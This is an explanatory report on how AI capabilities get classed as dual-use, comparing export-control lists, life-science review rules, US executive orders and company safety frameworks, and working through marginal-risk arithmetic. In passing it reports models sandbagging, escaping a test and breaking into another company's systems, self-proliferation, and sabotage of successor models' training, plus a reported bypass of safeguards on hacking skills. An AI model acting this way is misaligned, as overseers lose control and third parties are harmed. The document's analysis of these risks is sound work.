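# Which AI capabilities count as dual-use, and what capability evaluations should publish

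## What do "dual-use" and "capability evaluation" mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a dual-use capability is a model skill that people can use for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its programs or help a thief break into them. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories evaluate new models for dual-use skills, and they use the results to decide whether to release a model, which protections to put around it and what to tell the public. People use both terms in more than one way. "Dual-use" came to AI from arms control and biology, which use it to mean different things, and "evaluation" can refer to anything from a multiple-choice quiz to a trial with human volunteers.

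### Two senses of dual-use

In the older sense of "dual-use", which is used in arms control, a dual-use technology is one meant for civilians that also has military applications, as Lentzos explains in *Dual use in biology and biomedicine*. Nuclear technology is the standard example because it yields both electricity and the material for bombs. In *Creative Uses of IT*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter trace the concept's rise to the 1950s. Governments that restrict exports also use this sense. *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief on AI from the Centre for Future Generations, takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods that 42 countries recognise. This sense doesn't imply that the military use is wrong. Radar can guide airliners or warships, and a state that licenses its export mainly wants to know which country's navy will get it.

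In the life sciences, the contrast is between benefit and harm rather than between civilian and military use. One of the letters in Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* dates this usage to the period after 2001 and to an experiment in which Australian researchers inadvertently created a mousepox virus with a lethality of 100 percent. People feared what someone, military or civilian, might do with a poxvirus that lethal in humans. The World Health Organization's definition, which Riebe and her co-authors reproduce, likewise covers research that scientists intend for a clear benefit but that someone could easily misapply to do harm.

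The same letter distinguishes the civilian–military sense of "dual-use", which it describes as "less moral, and more strategic", from the beneficial–harmful sense, and gives good examples of the difference. A virus that kills everyone it infects is plainly harmful, but it makes a poor weapon for an army because nobody can control its spread after release. An apocalyptic cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, might accept that lack of control. A drug that relieves soldiers' post-traumatic stress is both military and beneficial.

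Both senses appear in AI policy, sometimes without a label to distinguish them. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the 2023 United States executive order on AI called general-purpose models "dual-use" because they might help develop biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence and deceive the public, or replicate themselves. That is mostly the life scientists' meaning. The European Union's AI Act covers some of the same dangers without using the word. Codebreaking is dual-use in both senses because it threatens ordinary people's bank accounts and messages, and armies and intelligence services have practised it for much longer.

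### Why the loose sense covers almost everything

The same AI capability can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. If a model can write a warm, personal letter in fluent German, a charity can use it to thank donors, and a fraudster can use it to coax a password out of a pensioner. The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* points out that technologies useful in industry and agriculture can also serve to make chemical weapons, so a model that explains industrial chemistry well has some value to someone who wants to make them. A model that can read and summarise fifty technical papers is useful to both a medical researcher and a poisoner.

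If "dual-use" means only that something could help someone do good and could help someone do harm, then even literacy is dual-use. Scholars have responded to this breadth in opposite ways. Lin (2016), as summarised by Riebe and colleagues, would not class information technology as dual-use in the way that physics, biology and chemistry are, because communication and information are general-purpose and do no direct harm in themselves. Forge (2010) kept the term but narrowed it. Under Forge's definition, an item is dual-use if its main purpose is not weapons and there is either a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will use it in an improvised weapon.

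Forge's definition excludes a lot, perhaps too much. Riebe and colleagues note that it leaves out any technology that does harm without being part of a weapon. For AI, that would exclude large-scale fraud. The definition also doesn't specify how high a risk must be to count as "sufficiently high". Still, Forge is right to add a condition, because the term "dual-use" alone doesn't determine which capabilities deserve special testing. The condition needs to address how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and how much of it the model itself would contribute.

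In AI research, a threat model is an explicit account of who could cause what harm, by which steps, with a model's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a search engine would give a poisoner the same summary as a model, just as quickly, the marginal risk of the model's summary is close to zero. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance at a task. An uplift study measures it by comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only the internet.

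### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes capability evaluations as tests that measure how AI models perform on certain tasks (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Google DeepMind had a simple one in 2023, a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model talked with a person who did not know the rules and tried to get them to say a word the researchers had chosen in advance. A high score is evidence that the model is skilled at manipulation, but not that it manipulates people without being asked to.

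That second matter belongs to a propensity evaluation. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the difference in a line: a capability is what a subject can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a formula that designers of human examinations have long used, in which the chance that a test-taker succeeds on an item is

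P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance always rises with θ, and a sets how sharply it rises as θ passes b. The chance is one half when θ equals b, and about 88 percent when a = 1 and θ is two units above b.

With a tendency, more is not always better. One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model picks the long shot and a timid one takes the safe $10, and both fail without any lack of arithmetic. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

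P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The chance of success is high between the limits, about one half at either limit, and lower outside them. If U goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the examination formula. A capability is therefore the special case in which having more of it never lowers the test-taker's chance of success.

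Someone who misuses a model's dual-use skills supplies the harmful intent, so the risk depends mainly on what the model can do and whether that person can get it to comply. The model's own tendencies also matter when the concern is harm that no user asked for.

### "Dangerous capability evaluations"

The phrase goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a proposal by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and non-profit groups. They asked developers to run "dangerous capability evaluations", to show whether a model could cause extreme harm, and "alignment evaluations", to show whether it had the propensity to. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its mix of capabilities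 would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it misbehaved.

They listed nine capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its surroundings and run copies of itself). Most of these help someone exert influence or threaten security, and a few would help a model evade human oversight. They left out browsing the internet and understanding text, "despite their potential relevance".

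The list reflects when it was written, and its boundary is hard to defend item by item. It includes long-horizon planning, which is as useful for building a hospital as for carrying out an attack, but omits mathematics and reading, even though hardly any attack could be carried out without reading. Shevlane and colleagues called the list non-exhaustive and noted that the riskiest scenarios combine several capabilities, some of which a human user can supply. This is a problem for any list of separate skills, because a modest ability may be the only one a particular attacker lacks.

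### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, which lets people compare models. The Network warns that usage varies. Its own guide calls each set of tasks an evaluation, while others call the set a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The wider meaning is useful because testing often includes expert judgement and uplift studies too. These other methods are needed because benchmark results alone do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evaluation gap".

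*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is displaying it. Confusing the two is one source of error. A model that solves a problem it hasn't seen before, without cheating, has the ability to solve it, but a model that fails may have the ability too. It may have misread the question, refused to answer, run out of time or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). GPT-3, for example, could already reason in steps when it came out, but Shevlane and colleagues recall that it took researchers many months to discover that prompting it to do so significantly improved its performance.

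Elicitation means closing this gap through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing effort. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of computing effort alone. They gave six models far larger budgets of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow, and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

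| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge across fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is based on only twelve problems, and both large gains had wide spreads, so their exact sizes mean little. But a tester who stopped at the usual budget would have underestimated these models in mathematics and been about right in medicine, and could not have told from the scores alone which estimate was too low. Feedback also affected the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they did not. Some real tasks provide this feedback automatically.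 For example, someone guessing a password finds out immediately whether it is right.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If an evaluator adjusts prompts on the same questions used for the final score, the score partly measures the adjustments. As a starting point, the Network suggests tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the items and keeping the rest unseen until the end. Guidance differs on how much ability elicitation should aim to reveal. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI, defines elicitation by the full range of ability that testers can likely reach, whereas the Network's guide allows a lower target if the purpose of the test calls for one. The higher target makes more sense for a hazardous skill because a determined attacker will not stop at the default settings.

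A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or stop. People ultimately care about risk, but a test score doesn't measure risk directly, so the threshold stands in for a limit on it. The protections are called safeguards, and they include refusals, filters, and limits on who gets access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several developers that could not rule out that their new models might help novices develop biological weapons, and so released them with additional safeguards. Safeguards also complicate testing, because a model that refuses a task can score the same as one that can't do it. A low score therefore means little unless the evaluator states whether the safeguards were on.

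Developers publish their results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which comes out with the model and describes its purpose, test performance and safety features. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, the public may get a summary, and the developer can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or expose commercial secrets.

### Two questions

Anyone who runs capability evaluations has to decide which capabilities count as "dual-use" in a sense strict enough to act on, and what to publish about the results. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to share worrying findings with other developers, regulators and scientists, but recognized in the same paper that sharing could also be hazardous. A published result can reveal that a new kind of attack is possible, other people can train their models on the test questions, and an elicitation technique that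 took experts months to work out may also help an attacker. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological skills on which models already match or exceed experts at some tasks, is a compromise. Its makers published it because they judged the benefits greater than the risks, but withheld one prompt on evading screening. When AI models made discoveries in codebreaking in the second half of 2026, both questions became practical: whether skill at mathematics now counted as a hazard, and whom the discoverers should tell.

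## How do older dual-use rules decide what is covered?

Under older dual-use rules, export officials classify civilian goods by their technical specifications, and reviewers of life-science research judge experiments by the results they can foresee. In 2023 the United States took a different approach to AI, classifying models by their size and potential ability.

### Export-control lists

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies the arms-control sense of "dual-use" to goods, software and technology, and adds anything usable for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That definition would cover a laptop, but an exporter normally needs a licence only for items on a list annexed to the regulation. Most of that list copies what states have agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar bodies. According to the University of Manchester's guidance for its researchers,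 officials classify an item "purely on technical specifications, regardless of the intended end-use".

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which updated the list, bases its licence requirement for quantum computers on their number of working qubits and their error rate. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits needs a licence if its basic two-qubit operation goes wrong at most once in 10,000 times. For 100 to 199 qubits the limit is once in 1,000, and it loosens further as the number of qubits rises. Every machine with 2,000 or more qubits needs a licence, whatever its error rate. The requirement is the same whether a laboratory wants to model drug molecules or break codes.

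An exporter can check a specification like this against a data sheet, but writing one takes longer because all of Wassenaar's members must agree. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a Russian veto blocked several additions, and a growing number of states, as well as the EU, then adopted the controls on their own. The quantum computers are listed in the EU's new "500" series, which Hogan Lovells' *EU updates Dual-Use Control List* describes as emerging technologies that the multilateral bodies had not agreed on. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations found no explicit entry for advanced AI models in any widely accepted multilateral framework.

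Dual-use rules can cover an unlisted model because of its connection to a listed item. The test depends on whether officials treat the model as software or technology.

Software counts if someone has "specially designed or modified" it for a listed purpose. For example, the EU list controls software specially designed or modified to generate or deliver "intrusion software". These are programs made to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take data or run an outsider's instructions. A general-purpose model may be able to write such a program, but nobody designed the model specially for that.

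These rules define "technology" as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. They control it only if it is "required", meaning that it is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that put the product on the list. If a listed laser reaches its controlled power because of a new cooling system, required technology includes the drawings of the cooling system but not those of the casing.

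Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI applied these tests to AI in 2026. Basic learning algorithms would mostly fail the "required" test, even when a developer uses them to build a controlled model, because they have so many other uses. Training data is harder to classify. Raw photographs of vehicles reveal little about their owner's plans, but the purpose is easier to see once someone has sorted and labelled them by type of tank. A finished model's data and design indicate its purpose, so a contractor's targeting model is fairly easy to classify, especially because many arms makers collect and label their own data. Off-the-shelf models that developers deliberately build for a wide range of uses are a harder case, because a buyer can still put one into a weapon. Brockmann accepts that export controls could not cover every transfer of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

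Hickey's argument in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) suggests that this gap will be larger for AI than for most goods, because broadly trained models are easy to switch from civilian to military work. A model that helps with medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one that answers customers could analyse intelligence. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, but they matter for the design test, which works best when converting a product takes a lot of effort and so leaves evidence of what someone wanted it for.

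Controls generally do not apply to software "in the public domain", which means that its maker has put no restrictions on passing it on. A developer can therefore exempt a model from the controls by publishing its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, even though publication makes the model available to everyone. Basic scientific research is also exempt from the controls on technology. That exemption may well cover a new theorem that later proves useful for breaking codes.

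Unlisted items can fall under catch-all controls, which do depend on the intended use. Under the EU regulation, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities have warned that an item may be meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles that could deliver them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must report it. Similar rules cover surveillance tools that may be used for internal repression, and member states can restrict other unlisted items for public security. These controls work only if somebody knows who the customer is and what they plan to do with the item. The seller of an industrial reactor usually has this information, but a company that sells access to a chatbot usually doesn't.

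The United States tried to control AI models this way on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, aimed at specific buyers. This one covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to every foreign national in the world, including those on Anthropic's staff. Someone had reportedly told officials about a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking skills. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut off access for all customers, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two weeks later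 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

The letter's legal weaknesses were the ones that the tests would predict. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item for which the models were required. The letter also treated use over the internet as an export, although Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. And it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a worldwide requirement. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting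 foreign access*. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Commerce had published no threshold that would have disproved it.

### Life-science rules

In biology the dangerous thing is often a finding, which has no specification to look up. A committee of the US National Research Council, with the geneticist Gerald Fink in the chair, therefore sorted experiments by what they would achieve. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually goes by the name of the Fink report. It listed seven "experiments of concern" that experts should review before anyone carried them out. They were experiments that would:

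- make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a pathogen resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

A researcher's good intentions do not take an experiment off this list. Neither does a plausible medical benefit, which many of these experiments have.

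US policy later added a general test. It defines "dual use research of concern" as life-science research that, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" excludes most of microbiology, which could help an attacker only after years of further work. Reviewers can then focus on the much rarer results that an attacker could use more or less as they stand.

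The Centre for Future Generations treats this definition of dual-use as broader than the arms-control one. It does cover a wider range of harms, but it covers a much narrower range of objects. The US government's 2024 policy on such research, which also covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, combined lists of agents with lists of outcomes. In its first category, for example, a project needed extra oversight if it involved a listed agent, reviewers could reasonably expect one of nine outcomes, and the result met the "directly misapplied" test. The policy worked through federal research funding. It encouraged but did not require oversight of purely computational work, including AI models that might help design a pathogen.

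That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement. The order also paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. Although the politics had changed a good deal since 2004, the order used the same method to define what was covered, again listing seven outcomes.

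For AI, this method has one advantage over an export list, since a reviewer has to consider what someone could do with the result. But it relies on foresight, which failed in the mousepox experiment, and AI developers often can't foresee what a model will be able to do. They train it on a huge range of text and then find out, sometimes months after release.

Applying the test to a general-purpose model also requires deciding whether the "result" is the model or each of its answers. If it is the model, reviewers have to anticipate millions of possible conversations. If it is each answer, they have to review conversations one by one, which is closer to the job of a safeguard than that of a research committee. The word "directly" is harder to apply too. A textbook leaves the further work to the reader, but a capable model can do some of it, so information that is only indirectly useful in a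 textbook may become directly useful in a chat.

### The 2023 definition and its successor

The order that the White House issued as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) did not rely on the purpose of a model or on a particular result. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" by five features. Such a model:

- is "trained on broad data";
- generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from the data without human labels;
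- has "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- is "applicable across a wide range of contexts";
- shows "high levels of performance" in work that seriously threatens security, the economy, or public health or safety, or "could be easily modified" to do so.

The definition gave three examples of what a covered model might do: substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or escape human control through deception. A model that could do these things met the definition even if safeguards made it refuse to do them for users.

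Nobody could check "high levels of performance" before a model existed, so the order used computing power to decide who had to report. Until the Commerce Department set better conditions, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. They had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

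The two parts of this scheme were not quite consistent. A model trained only on genetic sequences might have to be reported because its training exceeded 10²³ operations, even though it had too few parameters and too narrow a use to count as a dual-use foundation model. The lower limit was sensible, because a small specialised model can be hazardous, but it implied that size was a poor guide to hazard. Training compute also leaves out whatever happens after training. The larger token budgets that raised scores in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues would not have counted towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

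The fifth feature was closer to what matters, but the order did not specify how high a "high level" was, how much lowering was "substantial", or how much work still counted as an easy modification. It left those questions to later guidance, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, leaving little time to answer them. An order three days later, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, called for an AI action plan but did not create a new category of hazardous model.

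Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), created a new category called "covered frontier model". The criterion is skill at cyber operations, which agencies are to measure with a classified benchmark. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency rather than a civilian standards body, makes the final decision on each model. Participating developers give the government 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the idea to Wassenaar's treatment of lasers and sensors, though a major difference is that companies may decline to take part.

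Measuring a model's ability is better than guessing it from size. But the new category leaves out biology, and the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". Under the 2023 order, a developer could at least count its model's training operations to check whether it was covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the new definition to emerge inside the classified process, in which case a developer could not tell from public documents whether its model was covered.

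### One model under all three rules

The table shows how each approach would treat an imaginary assistant and some variations on it, with the 2023 order as it stood before revocation. The assistant has 400 billion parameters and was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It can summarise papers, prove theorems, and find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of systems, though it refuses to attack anyone. Its developer sells access over the internet.

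| Situation | Export-control list | Life-science rules | 2023 US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sells access to the assistant | Not listed; a catch-all may apply if a dangerous use is known or suspected | Not covered | Covered, despite the refusals |
| A contractor retrains it to produce intrusion software | Probably covered, as software "modified" for a listed purpose | Not covered | Covered |
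| A virologist uses it to plan work that would widen a listed virus's range of hosts | The model is not covered | The experiment needs review; the model does not | The model is covered; the experiment is irrelevant |
| The developer publishes the weights without restrictions | Generally exempt | Not covered | Covered |
| A rival matches its hacking skill with 8 billion parameters and 10²⁵ operations | Same as the original assistant | Not covered | Outside the definition, with no duty to report |

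The rules differ most on publication. Under the export rules, publishing a model's weights usually ends control, even though the developer can then no longer refuse anyone access. Under the 2023 order, a published model stayed within the definition. The words "could be easily modified" fit such a model especially well, because anyone with the weights can try to train it to stop refusing requests.

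The small rival shows the opposite weakness. It would help a thief as much as the large assistant would, but the 2023 order treated the two differently because their developers had built them differently. The 2026 order could cover both if their developers volunteered them for testing.

Suppose the large assistant discovers a faster way to break a widely used cipher. The EU list mentions cryptanalysis, which it defines as analysing a cryptographic system to derive secret values or the original text. But the discovery is a piece of mathematics, its author could call it basic research, and the control on technology no longer applies once it is public. The 2023 order gave no example about codes, although the threat to security might have been serious enough to qualify. The biologists' test has no legal force here, but it suits the case best, because the risk depends on whether someone could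 apply the attack directly to real messages or would need another decade of work and an impossible amount of computing. Judging that requires facts about the attacker and the target, which a model's specification and size don't provide. Misuse guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the AI companies' own safety frameworks start from such facts.

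## Which tests separate a hazardous capability from an ordinary one?

AI companies decide which capabilities to treat as hazards mainly by asking who could do serious harm with a model's help, and whether those people could have done it without that help. A company usually chooses an area to watch, such as biology or hacking, and then sets capability thresholds within it. OpenAI has published explicit criteria for choosing the area, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on the thresholds.

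### OpenAI's five criteria

The criteria come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September 2026.

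OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to a severe harm and that advanced AI makes possible.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
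- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI says three areas meet all the criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). A capability that fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm may become a "Research Category". OpenAI promises to study these categories but doesn't promise to measure them before every major release.

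The plausibility test excludes very little, since even the ability to read would pass it. The severity test excludes much more, including the theft of a single pension, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether it would add up small harms by separate criminals. A hundred million frauds of $2,000 each, for example, would total $200 billion.

The "net new" criterion best distinguishes a hazardous skill from an ordinary one such as literacy. It also covers harms that were already possible, if a model makes them cheaper or available to more people. For example, an intelligence agency could already break into a well-defended network in 2021, but the outcome still counts as new if a model lets a small gang do it, or lets the agency do it a thousand times for the same money. Most of the harms that worry AI companies are of this kind.

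The last criterion excludes slow harms that society has time to correct. This is reasonable because protections inside a model matter most when the harm can't be corrected later. But slow harms can also go unnoticed until they are hard to reverse, and people disagree about which harms those are. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria.

OpenAI sets two thresholds within each area. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives anyone with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available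 in 2021.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) describes particular situations that call for stronger protections, rather than giving a general checklist like OpenAI's. It focuses on "catastrophic risk", with examples such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, so its bar for harm is higher than OpenAI's.

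Anthropic describes the attackers in more detail. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic's baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

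Another threshold covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic currently tests for it only in AI research. A model would cross it by replacing the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to accelerate further.

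Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage with lasting, global consequences. Whether a system meets it depends on the system's skill, but also on how much people rely on the system and what it can access. The same model could therefore be an ordinary assistant in a travel agency and a hazard inside an AI company, where it might tamper with the training of its successors.

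The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels". The company identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to one of those paths. For several kinds of misuse, the level refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale, which is close to a definition of marginal risk. Google DeepMind has a level for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI leaves out. The two companies reached different lists from similar concerns, so criteria of this kind narrow the choice of capabilities but don't fully determine it.

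### How far an attacker still has to go

All three companies' thresholds depend on what the attacker already has. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates this with a gate and a ladder. The gate marks the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor climbs towards it on a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff and access. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to cause, not how bad it would be. A model adds rungs by supplying information, writing code or working out why something failed.

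Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a weapon takes ten steps. A novice can complete the first two, and a well-equipped laboratory can complete the first eight. A model that helps with only the last two steps would let the laboratory finish the weapon but leave the novice about where they were. An evaluator who tested only novices would report that the model made little difference. This is a good reason to test for more than one kind of attacker, as Anthropic's two weapons thresholds require.

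On this view a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". CSIS recommends that evaluators establish six things:

- the harmful outcome and the point at which it becomes feasible;
- the actor, and what that actor already has;
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
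- the human work and physical obstacles that remain;
- whether the same skill also helps defenders.

The ladder is a simplification. Real attackers can hire an expert, steal a material or choose an easier target, so the rungs have no fixed order. The picture shows only whether an actor can reach the gate, not how often anyone will try or succeed.

CSIS compares its approach to that of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's revised draft of January 2025 made marginal risk central, so developers should ask how much risk a model adds, not only whether it can produce something alarming.

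### Marginal risk in numbers

The idea can be written as a formula:

marginal risk = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × harm per success

The figures in this example are invented. Criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to lock companies' computers and demand a ransom, and 10 percent succeed. A new model raises the success rate to 14 percent. Each success costs the victim $5 million.

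1,000 × (0.14 − 0.10) × $5 million = $200 million a year

Losses total $700 million with the model and would have been $500 million without it, so the model added $200 million. Counting every attack in which criminals used the model could greatly overstate the harm it added.

The formula assumes that the number of attempts stays constant, which is often wrong. If the model makes attacks so easy that criminals make 1,500 attempts a year, total losses rise to 1,500 × 0.14 × $5 million, or $1.05 billion, an increase of $550 million. When the number of attempts or the harm per success also changes, an evaluator has to calculate total losses with the model and subtract total losses without it. CSIS's emphasis on who can achieve an outcome is relevant here because a model that brings in new attackers changes the number of attempts.

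The formula also gives rare catastrophes and common crimes the same marginal risk when the expected added harm is equal. If there are two attempts a year to start a deadly outbreak that would do $200 billion of harm, and the model raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, the marginal risk is 2 × 0.0005 × $200 billion, which is again $200 million a year. OpenAI's severity criterion would keep the outbreak and drop the ransom attacks, which requires a judgment about which harms matter most that the formula doesn't include. That judgment is defensible because insurers and the police can deal with a steady stream of break-ins, but nobody can insure a society against a pandemic.

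The outbreak figure is also much less certain. An insurer could check the success rate of ransom attacks against a year of claims, but no experiment could show whether the chance of starting an outbreak had risen to 2, 6 or 51 in 10,000. The marginal risk would be $40 million at 2 in 10,000 and $2 billion at 51 in 10,000. The formula shows which assumption a conclusion depends on, but its output for a rare event is too uncertain to count as a measurement, so evaluators test whether a model removes a particular bottleneck.

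### When defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders can use the same model. Suppose that the companies in the ransom example use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and that once the repairs are in place, only 7 percent of attacks succeed, even with the model's help. With attempts back at 1,000, the change in harm is now

1,000 × (0.07 − 0.10) × $5 million = −$150 million a year.

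The model now prevents harm overall, but repairs take time, and attackers can exploit the old flaws until they are fixed. In the table, the attempts are spread evenly over the first year, and only the repair delay varies.

| Months before repairs take effect | Added harm before repairs | Harm avoided after repairs | Net change in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $150 million | −$150 million |
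| 3 | $50 million | $112.5 million | −$62.5 million |
| 6 | $100 million | $75 million | +$25 million |
| 9 | $150 million | $37.5 million | +$112.5 million |

The sign changes at about five months. The model's skill is the same in every row, so no test of the model alone could show which row applies.

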